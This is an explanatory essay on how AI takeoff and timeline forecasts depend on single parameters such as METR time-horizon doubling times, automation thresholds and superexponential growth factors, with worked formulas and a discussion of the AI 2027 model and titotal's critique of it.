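# How sensitive AI takeoff forecasts are to single parameters, and how to show it

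## What a takeoff forecast is and what goes into it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human capabilities. Forecasters expect a feedback loop to drive it, in which AI systems that can do part of the research help build better systems, which then do more of it. To estimate when takeoff will happen and how fast, forecasters write mathematical models that calculate AI capability over time from quantities such as the supply of computer chips and the number of human researchers.

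A takeoff model forecasts timelines and takeoff durations. A timeline is the date when AI reaches a stated milestone, and a takeoff duration is the time between two stated milestones. Both can depend heavily on a few numbers that nobody has measured well. A reader who sees only the resulting year cannot tell which numbers those are, or how much the year would change if one of them were wrong.

### Milestones

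The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts the course of AI, estimates when an automated coder (AC) will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Superintelligence (ASI) is far more capable than AC, and much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines "much better" as a gap between ASI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. To get from AC to ASI, AI has to acquire research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Until it does, people still have to decide which code is worth writing, even if AI writes all of it.

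Other forecasters choose different start and end points for takeoff. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 model, measured it from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. By their definition, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is a more demanding milestone than AC. Two forecasts of a two-year takeoff can therefore cover different ranges of progress, and changing a definition can move a forecast date without any new evidence about AI.

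### Time horizon and effective compute

Many forecasters extrapolate AI capability using the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Lifland and Jurkovic built their model in the spring of 2025, they set the current 80% time horizon at 15 minutes, the value for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI may finish a task much sooner than a human would, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AIs were about five times as fast as people on METR's tasks.

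Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It measures the inputs to an AI rather than its capabilities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the AI, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Software efficiency rises when better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, built its economic model *GATE* (2025) around effective compute. The *GATE* paper cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, which means software efficiency grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 each year.

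Estimates of that gain vary considerably. For the small forecasting model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa put it at 5 times a year for January 2026. He assumed that training compute grows 2.6 times a year, so effective compute in the model initially grows 13 times a year. With the GATE paper's slower figures, it would grow 4 to 7 times a year. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. Epoch AI cautions that a single number for software efficiency hides how much the effect of an improvement can differ between small and large training runs.

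### The main models

The models grew out of one another, and each author kept some parts and replaced others.

- Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts, she then adjusted for algorithmic progress and worked out when AI developers could afford it.
- Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added the feedback loop, with AI taking over research tasks bit by bit. Epoch AI wrote the code, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website on which visitors can change the inputs.
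- GATE (March 2025) places the loop inside a whole economy: automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into chips and research.
- The AI 2027 models (April 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped the comparison with the brain and, in the simpler of their two methods, extended METR's time-horizon trend up to the superhuman coder; a separate takeoff forecast covered the steps from there to ASI.
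- The AI Futures Model (December 2025) replaced them. It runs from the present through AC to ASI in one simulation, with compute, coding and research taste as separate ingredients.
- Kwa's model (February 2026) cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. It has no separate research taste, so he offers it as a model of timelines and not of takeoff.

### One turn of the loop

Kwa's version is simple enough to follow by hand. Human labour and compute for each coming year are assumptions, not results of the model. For example, the workforce is assumed to double annually until 2029. Labour and compute together produce research, with diminishing returns to extra labour. Research raises software efficiency, though each further gain may be harder. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by compute, and as it rises, AI can do a larger share of AI research tasks.

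Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, the same workforce moves to the remaining 1 − *f*, and the labour on each of those grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). He guesses that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would give each remaining task between 1.33 and 2 times the human labour it would have had without AI. At 90% automation the factor would be 10, and at 99% it would be 100.

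One of Kwa's parameters sets how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing half of the tasks to doing 73% of them. His range for it runs from about 4.5-fold to about 67-fold. If effective compute kept growing 13 times a year, this step would take 7 months at the low end and 20 months at the high end. That nearly threefold difference doesn't include feedback, which would magnify it. By the end of the step, each remaining task would have 3.7 times the labour it would have without automation, up from twice at the start, and the extra labour would feed into the next step. Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around".

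Takeoff models differ in which feedback loops they include. In Davidson's model, investors spend more once AI's promise becomes clear, and in GATE, spending on chips responds to economic growth. Kwa and the AI Futures Project fix the future supply of compute in advance, so in their models AI speeds up research but does not increase the supply of hardware.

### Parameters, structural choices and random draws

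A parameter is a number that a modeller puts into the equations, such as the fivefold yearly gain in software efficiency. A structural choice is a decision about the form of the equations. Kwa, for example, chose a curve on which AI approaches full automation of research without ever reaching it. In the AI Futures Model, AI does all the coding once it reaches a certain level of capability. No setting of Kwa's eight parameters reproduces that full automation, so varying only the parameters can't show how much the choice of curve matters.

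Some modellers treat the choice between model structures as another uncertain input and give each structure a probability. Lifland gave a 45% probability to time horizons growing exponentially, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth. The faster structure has its own parameter, the reduction in time from each doubling to the next, which he and Jurkovic set at 10%.

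Forecasters are unsure of nearly every input, so they usually run a model many times. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each parameter from a stated range, runs the model, records the result and repeats. Epoch AI drew 10,000 samples for the Full Takeoff Model. If half of the runs reach a milestone by a certain year, that year is the median forecast.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research organisation Forethought, shows the method in its simplest form, with three key inputs. Forethought assumed that capabilities would at first grow 2 to 32 times as fast once AI had automated AI research. It gave a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate, and assumed that software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. It used a log-uniform distribution for both ranges, so a speed-up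 of 2 to 4 times is as likely as one of 16 to 32 times.

The percentages a forecast produces are no better supported than the ranges put into it, and drawing ten thousand samples from a guessed range doesn't change that. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

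### Sensitivity and importance

A forecast's sensitivity to a parameter is how much its output changes when the parameter changes by a given amount. The parameter's importance is how much of the output's uncertainty comes from uncertainty about the parameter.

A forecast can be very sensitive to a parameter that contributes little to its uncertainty. Suppose, as an invented example, that a milestone needs ten more doublings of some quantity, followed by a period of engineering to make the system cheap enough to use. An extra month in the doubling time delays the milestone by ten months, while an extra month of engineering delays it by one, so the date is ten times as sensitive to the doubling time. But suppose also that the doubling time is well measured, with a standard deviation of 0.1 months, while the engineering time has a standard deviation of 10 months. The doubling time then contributes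 10 × 0.1 = 1 month to the standard deviation of the date, and the engineering contributes 1 × 10 = 10 months. If the two uncertainties are independent, their squares add, so the total variance is 1 + 100 = 101. The engineering accounts for 99% of it, so a forecaster with limited time should work on that estimate first.

Some guesses are that wide. Lifland and Jurkovic gave an 80% interval of half a month to 30 months for the time needed to make an AI coder fast and cheap enough.

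A parameter's importance also depends on how much uncertainty the modeller assigns to it. A parameter fixed at one number in a Monte Carlo simulation adds nothing to the spread of the results, however strongly it affects the forecast. Something similar happened with Cotra's forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who also helped to write *AI 2027*, compared her inputs with figures that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she had estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, and the figure from the later data was 200%. She had relied mainly on a paper about image classifiers and lowered its rate of progress for reasons she explained. She also acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

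Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Changing only the figure for algorithmic progress raises that factor to about 8.3. Alexander describes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion, between the AI of 2020 and the target. Closing that gap takes roughly 22 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

Critics spent much of their effort on the stranger biological anchors, but Alexander says that dropping all but the most plausible barely changes the estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did object that Cotra had entered algorithmic efficiency as a single value, which made her model overconfident. Alexander thinks a range might have exposed the problem in time. He judges her headline date to be about twenty years too late, based on what forecasters now expect, because the event has not happened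 yet.

### Planning around a year

People act on these dates. Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that one purpose of *AI 2027* was to help readers prioritise their work. The year in the title was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved later, though the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and the team kept the date. The year was not calculated from the numerical timelines forecast, which came later in the project and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

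Headline dates also change quickly. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AC more than a year earlier in the first three months after the AI Futures Model came out, partly because METR had revised its time-horizon measure and tested new systems.

Resting a forecast on one number is not in itself a mistake. An earlier Astral Codex Ten essay on the Full Takeoff Model calls it "no sin" to hinge on one very important value. Its concern is that a model with sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones appears to depend on many of them, and readers will judge it accordingly. Kwa had a similar complaint about the AI Futures Model, which he found "extremely sensitive" to time horizon in a way he would not endorse, and he left time horizons out of his own model.

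## Doubling times and thresholds in a steady trend

The simplest way to forecast a date from time horizons is to assume that they keep doubling at a constant pace and calculate when they will be long enough for an automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from this extrapolation and adds changes in compute, labour and AI's own contribution to research. The basic calculation needs three numbers: the present horizon, the doubling time, and the threshold, which is the horizon at which the forecaster considers the milestone reached.

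### The formula

Suppose that the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months. After t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Setting H(t) equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

t = T × log₂(threshold / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the threshold. For example, going from 1 hour to 8 hours takes three doublings, so log₂(8) = 3.

The wait is proportional to the doubling time T, so a 10% longer T makes the wait 10% longer. The threshold and the present horizon have a much weaker effect, because they affect the wait only through the logarithm of their ratio. Doubling the threshold adds one doubling time to the wait, whatever its original value, and so does halving the present horizon. A threshold ten times as high adds 3.3 doubling times.

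For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. METR added an early version of the model to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026. A work-year is about 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Hours | Doublings needed | Wait if T = 4 months | Wait if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 167 | 5.8 | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
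| One work-year | 2,000 | 9.3 | 3.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 125 work-years | 250,000 | 16.3 | 5.4 years | 9.5 years |

Two different pairs of assumptions give 5.4 years, or roughly October 2031. One forecaster sets the threshold at one work-year and expects horizons to double every 7 months. Another sets it at 125 work-years and expects horizons to double every 4 months. If horizons turned out to double every 4 months, the first forecaster would have to move the date more than two years earlier, while the second wouldn't have to change anything.

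The table also shows that the doubling time matters more when the threshold is farther away. Adding a month to the doubling time delays reaching the one-month threshold by 5.8 months and the 125-year threshold by 16.3 months.

### How fast horizons double

METR (2026) published three doubling times in January with Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its task suite. They differ in how far back the data go. The last two columns below show the formula's results for each doubling time, again starting from 3.1 hours.

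| Data since | Doubling time | Wait for one work-year | Wait for 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 5.0 years | 8.8 years |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |

METR calculated these doubling times from 50% horizons, but it describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. The choice of window alone more than doubles the wait. Statistical error adds further uncertainty. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-year threshold between 2.7 and 4.1 years away.

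The result also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

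Short windows are also weak evidence because METR's measurements are noisy. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals of GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, even though the later model was obviously better. The essay accepts the trend over several years but argues that the measurements can't show what happens within shorter periods.

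Even a perfect measurement of the recent pace would not show whether it will last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards expecting a return to the long-run average. AI companies had begun in 2024 to scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He argued that they could not keep scaling it at the same rate once it took up most of their training compute. The models METR tested over the next few months stayed on the fast trend, and by April he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time.

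*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a different reason to be careful with the recent trend. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's revised figures put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at 60, so AIs passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in about two years. A doubling time fitted to those years may be too short for later ones.

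However, progress did not slow down right after the easy stretch. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper, doubling every three and a half months. METR also warned in the post that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Errors in the present horizon

METR does not observe a time horizon directly. It has each AI attempt each task several times, fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon h and a slope β, and the 80% horizon follows from them:

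80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β = 0.5 it is only a sixteenth.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this step. Its software had penalised steep slopes, so all the curves came out too shallow. As METR (2026) reported later that month, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. A 20% reduction would delay the date forecast from 50% horizons by about a third of a doubling time, or 1.3 months if the doubling time is 4 months. METR's January doubling times predate the correction.

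The fitting method can also produce odd results. METR took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which can only raise the model's success rate. Its 50% horizon still fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

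METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did very well. But a factor of two in the horizon shifts the forecast date for reaching a threshold by only one doubling time.

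Measurements become less reliable near the top of the scale. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours. Of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, METR timed people completing only 5 and estimated the length of the rest. Few tasks are hard enough to show where a very capable AI's success rate falls, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 3.1 hours in the worked example is below that limit, but every threshold in the example is far above it, and even one work-month is more than five times as long as the longest task.

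Errors that multiply all the horizons by the same factor do not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a 4-month doubling time, a 10% error in the doubling time changes the time to reach a threshold of one work-year by 3.7 months, nearly as much as the 4.8 months from shifting the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

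That reanalysis could not rule out that METR had people with more skill attempt the longer tasks, a bias Kokotajlo also noticed. Skilled people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would be doubling faster than METR's trend indicates.

METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with new evaluations of public models, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs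 useful.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's trend fail for real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal AI use, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant. If AIs always needed a benchmark horizon ten times as long as the real task, the forecaster could raise the threshold tenfold, which adds 3.3 doublings. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the doubling time for real work is longer and the whole wait grows in proportion. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether the gap is constant or growing.

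### How long a horizon an automated coder needs

METR's data don't include the threshold, and forecasters disagree about it by factors of a hundred or more. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for *AI 2027* used thresholds of 1.5 months and 10 years for the superhuman coder. These are 6.3 doublings apart, or about two years at a 4-month doubling time and nearly four years at 7 months. For the AI Futures Model, Lifland raised his median to 125 years. Kokotajlo's median was 3 years, and he wondered whether a month might be enough or whether it would take a century.

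Lifland explained the disagreement in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder can get by with a lower success rate, and that the tasks it has to automate are shorter. They also count the time for teamwork differently. If 125 engineers work on a project for a year, adding up their hours gives a task of 125 work-years, but much of it may consist of separate pieces that AIs could do in parallel. METR does not count easily divisible work as one long task. Kokotajlo also argues that the AI may only need to handle tasks long enough for it to start improving quickly, after which its horizon stays ahead of whatever task comes next. Lifland says he does not fully understand this argument.

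Some readers of the AI Futures Project's blog argued for low thresholds too. One calculated that a programmer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time coding does about 10 years of coding, so an AI that reliably completes 10-year tasks would already be beyond any individual. The same reader thought a one-month threshold might be enough, since an AI that finishes a month's work in 20 minutes is superhuman in an obvious sense. Another objected that METR tests AIs with generic scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work, and argued that better scaffolding could split a long project into parts that the AI can check as it goes. The project replied that METR had since tried other scaffolds and become more confident in its own, but that lowering the threshold a bit would be reasonable.

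A threshold longer than a human career makes more sense given how METR's tasks differ from real work. The tasks are self-contained, and software can score the results. METR bases task lengths on the times of people who, like new hires, have little background knowledge of each task and take longer than someone who knows the code. METR later found that AIs do substantially worse when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work. An AI might therefore need a very long horizon on these tasks before it could take over a few weeks of a real engineer's job. This supports a threshold well above the length of actual coding projects, but not 125 years in particular.

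There may be no correct time horizon to use as the threshold. Kokotajlo finds it natural to interpret a time horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length then has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. He and his colleagues take this as a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. Anyone who assumes a steady trend has to interpret the horizon differently.

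### The effect on published forecasts

In December 2025 Kokotajlo ran the AI Futures Model with a purely exponential trend and his other settings unchanged. The automated coder arrived in 2034, five years later than in his preferred version. When he also shortened the doubling time to about 4 months, it arrived in 2030. His median doubling time was then 5.5 months, so the steady formula would have cut the wait by 27%, giving a date around the end of 2031 or in 2032. The date moves more in the full model, probably because the model assumes that compute and the human workforce will grow more slowly later on, and with a faster trend the coder arrives before some of those slow years.

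In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo reduced his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. They cited METR's new results and their own further analysis of the data. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

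The steady formula shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes contributed. Starting from 3.1 hours, the wait is 60 months with his old numbers and 37 with his new ones. The shorter doubling time accounts for 14 to 16 months of the 23-month difference, depending on which change one makes first, and the lower threshold accounts for the rest.

Lifland ran the same kind of comparison in the full model, starting from Kokotajlo's April settings. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the forecast for the automated coder from June to October 2028. Then raising the threshold from 1 year to 125 moved it to December 2029, a delay of 14 months. With steady doubling, the higher threshold would have delayed it by 31 months. Later doublings are faster in the full model, so a high threshold adds less delay there than in the simple formula.

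By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was relying less on time horizons, partly because the threshold was so unclear. It added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For uplift it assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder:

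5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives roughly May 2028. The threshold is less of a problem here, because replacing 20 with 32, the median value in the full model, adds only three and a half months. The present level matters much more. Anthropic employees put their own uplift at 4 on average, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR experiment, would lengthen it to 44 months.

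The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The main new evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical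 rate, mostly because of AI itself. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons grew at a steady pace twice as fast as before, the wait for a one-year threshold would fall from 5.4 years, at the old 7-month doubling time, to 2.7 years. METR's range would put the wait between 1.8 and 4.2 years.

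## When each doubling comes faster than the last

The steady formula gives every doubling the same length, but some forecasters expect each doubling to be shorter than the one before. The doubling-difficulty factor, d, is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first doubling takes 6 months and d is 0.9, the second takes 5.4 months and the third 4.9. Growth is exponential when d is 1, faster than exponential (superexponential) when d is below 1, and slower than exponential when d is above 1.

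### The formula

If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

S = T + Td + Td² + … + Td^(n−1)

Multiplying the sum by d moves every term one place along, so dS starts at Td and ends at Td^n. Subtracting dS from S cancels everything except T and Td^n. This leaves S(1 − d) = T(1 − d^n), or

S = T(1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

The formula doesn't work when d is 1, but the total is then nT, as before. When d is below 1, d^n approaches zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − d). Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the time horizon is infinite at the end of it.

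For example, suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and the milestone is 16 doublings away. Sixteen doublings would raise Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from 3.1 hours to about 100 work-years.

| d | Time for 16 doublings | Length of a 17th doubling | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11.8 years | 13 months | never |
| 1.00 | 8.0 years | 6 months | never |
| 0.95 | 5.6 years | 2.6 months | 10 years |
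| 0.90 | 4.1 years | 1.1 months | 5 years |
| 0.80 | 2.4 years | 5 days | 2.5 years |

Lowering d from 1 to 0.95 shortens the wait by 30%. Under steady growth, the doubling time would have to fall from 6 months to 4.2 to have the same effect. The factor matters more when the milestone is farther away, because it applies again at every doubling. Over 6 doublings, the same change shortens the wait by only 12%.

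The threshold and the present horizon lose most of their influence, so the date depends almost entirely on T and d. Doubling the threshold adds one more doubling at the end of the series, which takes 6 months at d = 1 and about 5 days at d = 0.8. In the last row of the table, even an infinitely high threshold would add less than a month to the wait. Halving the present horizon has the same effect as doubling the threshold if T and d stay the same.

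### The curve in the AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic used such a curve in the time-horizon model they published with *AI 2027*. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. Each doubling took 10% less time than the last in the superexponential runs (d = 0.9) and 10% more in the runs with slower growth (d = 1.1).

The formula gives the following waits for their two thresholds, 1.5 months for Jurkovic and 10 years for Lifland.

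| Growth | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Wait for 1.5 months | Wait for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 45% | 40% | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| d = 1 | 45% | 50% | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| d = 1.1 | 10% | 10% | 5.9 years | 14.0 years |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. With steady growth, their dates are more than two years apart, but with d = 0.9 they are under eight months apart. With d = 0.9, the horizon also becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, or around the end of 2028, whatever the threshold.

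In every run, the simulation also sped up AI research as AI improved. A run with d = 1 was therefore exponential only before this adjustment, and in calendar time its doublings got shorter too. The waits in the table leave out this speed-up, which brings all the dates forward. They also leave out the extra months that the model allowed for making the coder fast and cheap.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting d to be below 1. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with 7 months for the whole period since 2019. They also thought that people find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks.

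### titotal's critique

Their forecast described the curve in a sentence, without an equation. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked the equation out from the description and the code. titotal, a computational physicist, objected to many parts of the forecast, and to this curve most of all. Written with d, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − (1 − d)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln d)

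For d below 1 the exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the expression in brackets reaches zero, at t = T/(1 − d). That date doesn't depend on H₀ or the threshold. titotal pointed out that even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the model would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Such a curve might still be a usable approximation over a short period, as titotal acknowledged, but it would need strong evidence.

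titotal found the evidence weak. A recent speed-up could be a temporary bump or a move to a faster exponential, and many curves besides this one would fit it. As for the step from one month to two, AIs learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to. titotal showed that this would make progress look faster than it really was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

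The simulation also used fixed values for the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% reduction per doubling, although METR's chart showed error bars around the starting horizon. Leaving out uncertainty about the reduction matters much more. With d = 0.9 and Lifland's threshold, halving the starting horizon adds less than a month to the wait, while raising d to 0.95 adds 14 months.

Lifland had by then changed this part of the model. In his May 2025 update, only a quarter of the runs began with superexponential growth, and the chance of switching to it rose with the time horizon. This delayed the median superhuman coder in the time-horizon model by 5 months. He also gave the reduction per doubling a range of values, which delayed the median by 1 month. The reduction could still matter, because varying it can widen the range of dates while barely moving the median.

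### Testing the curve by changing the start

A Reddit user had tried an extreme version of this test before the critique appeared. According to titotal, the user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035.

The formula explains both results. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these doublings add more than 13 years to the wait before any help from AI research, while with d = 0.9 they add 8 months. The steady runs therefore moved far into the future and made the median later, but the superexponential runs stayed close together and kept the peak in place.

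A further test, posted on a forum, kept only the superexponential runs and varied the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours. The predicted dates barely changed, even though the longest starting horizon was almost a million times the shortest.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in full in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted the mathematics but thought that a test that lowers the starting horizon should also shift the whole curve to the right. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. For example, suppose the doubling time is 5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes and d is 0.9. An AI with a one-millisecond horizon would then have a doubling time of 40 months and would need about 29 years to reach 15 minutes.

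The shift makes sense when someone imagines a less capable AI, but it does not help with measurement errors. If METR's horizons were all too long by the same factor, the observed doubling time would be the same, so the forecaster would have no reason to change it. The superexponential date would hardly move, so a forecaster who relies on this curve learns little from better measurements of the present horizon.

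### Does a superhuman AI have an infinite horizon?

In the same reply, the AI Futures Project defended superexponential growth itself. It began with the argument that an AI able to do every task people can do has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. METR's original time-horizon paper contains the same argument.

Lifland and Jurkovic had been less sure in April, because METR grades AIs on how often they succeed, and an AI could be better than people at tasks of every length and still succeed less often on longer ones. By December Lifland thought an infinite horizon was likely, though he still considered it possible that the success rate would eventually fall below 80%. An AI that is better than people at planning and correcting mistakes may succeed more often on very long tasks, since it also gets more time and computing power for them. Or its success rate may fall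 with task length but level off above 80%, which would also give it an infinite 80% horizon.

He supported this with a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times as fast. They could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt had about a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 80% of the time. The argument works only if the attempts are independent and the programmers can tell which one succeeded, and neither is certain on a project lasting years.

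titotal did not think that horizons should shoot up to infinity, since a person with an unlimited number of years could accomplish a great deal. Part of this disagreement is about what a time horizon measures. If it measures how hard a task is in itself, for example by the number of steps, there will always be a harder task. If it only compares the AI with people, the AI has to match them at every length and nothing more. The AI Futures Project uses the comparison with people, but adds that the AI must finish as fast as they do and use no more than a matching share of the company's computing power.

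With the AI 2027 numbers, the horizon would grow from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. In the forum discussion, titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since computing power, data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and the model already included AI's help with research separately. Lifland answered that long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as making plans, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes. People apply these skills repeatedly within one project, so an improvement helps with every long task at once. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to acquire field by field.

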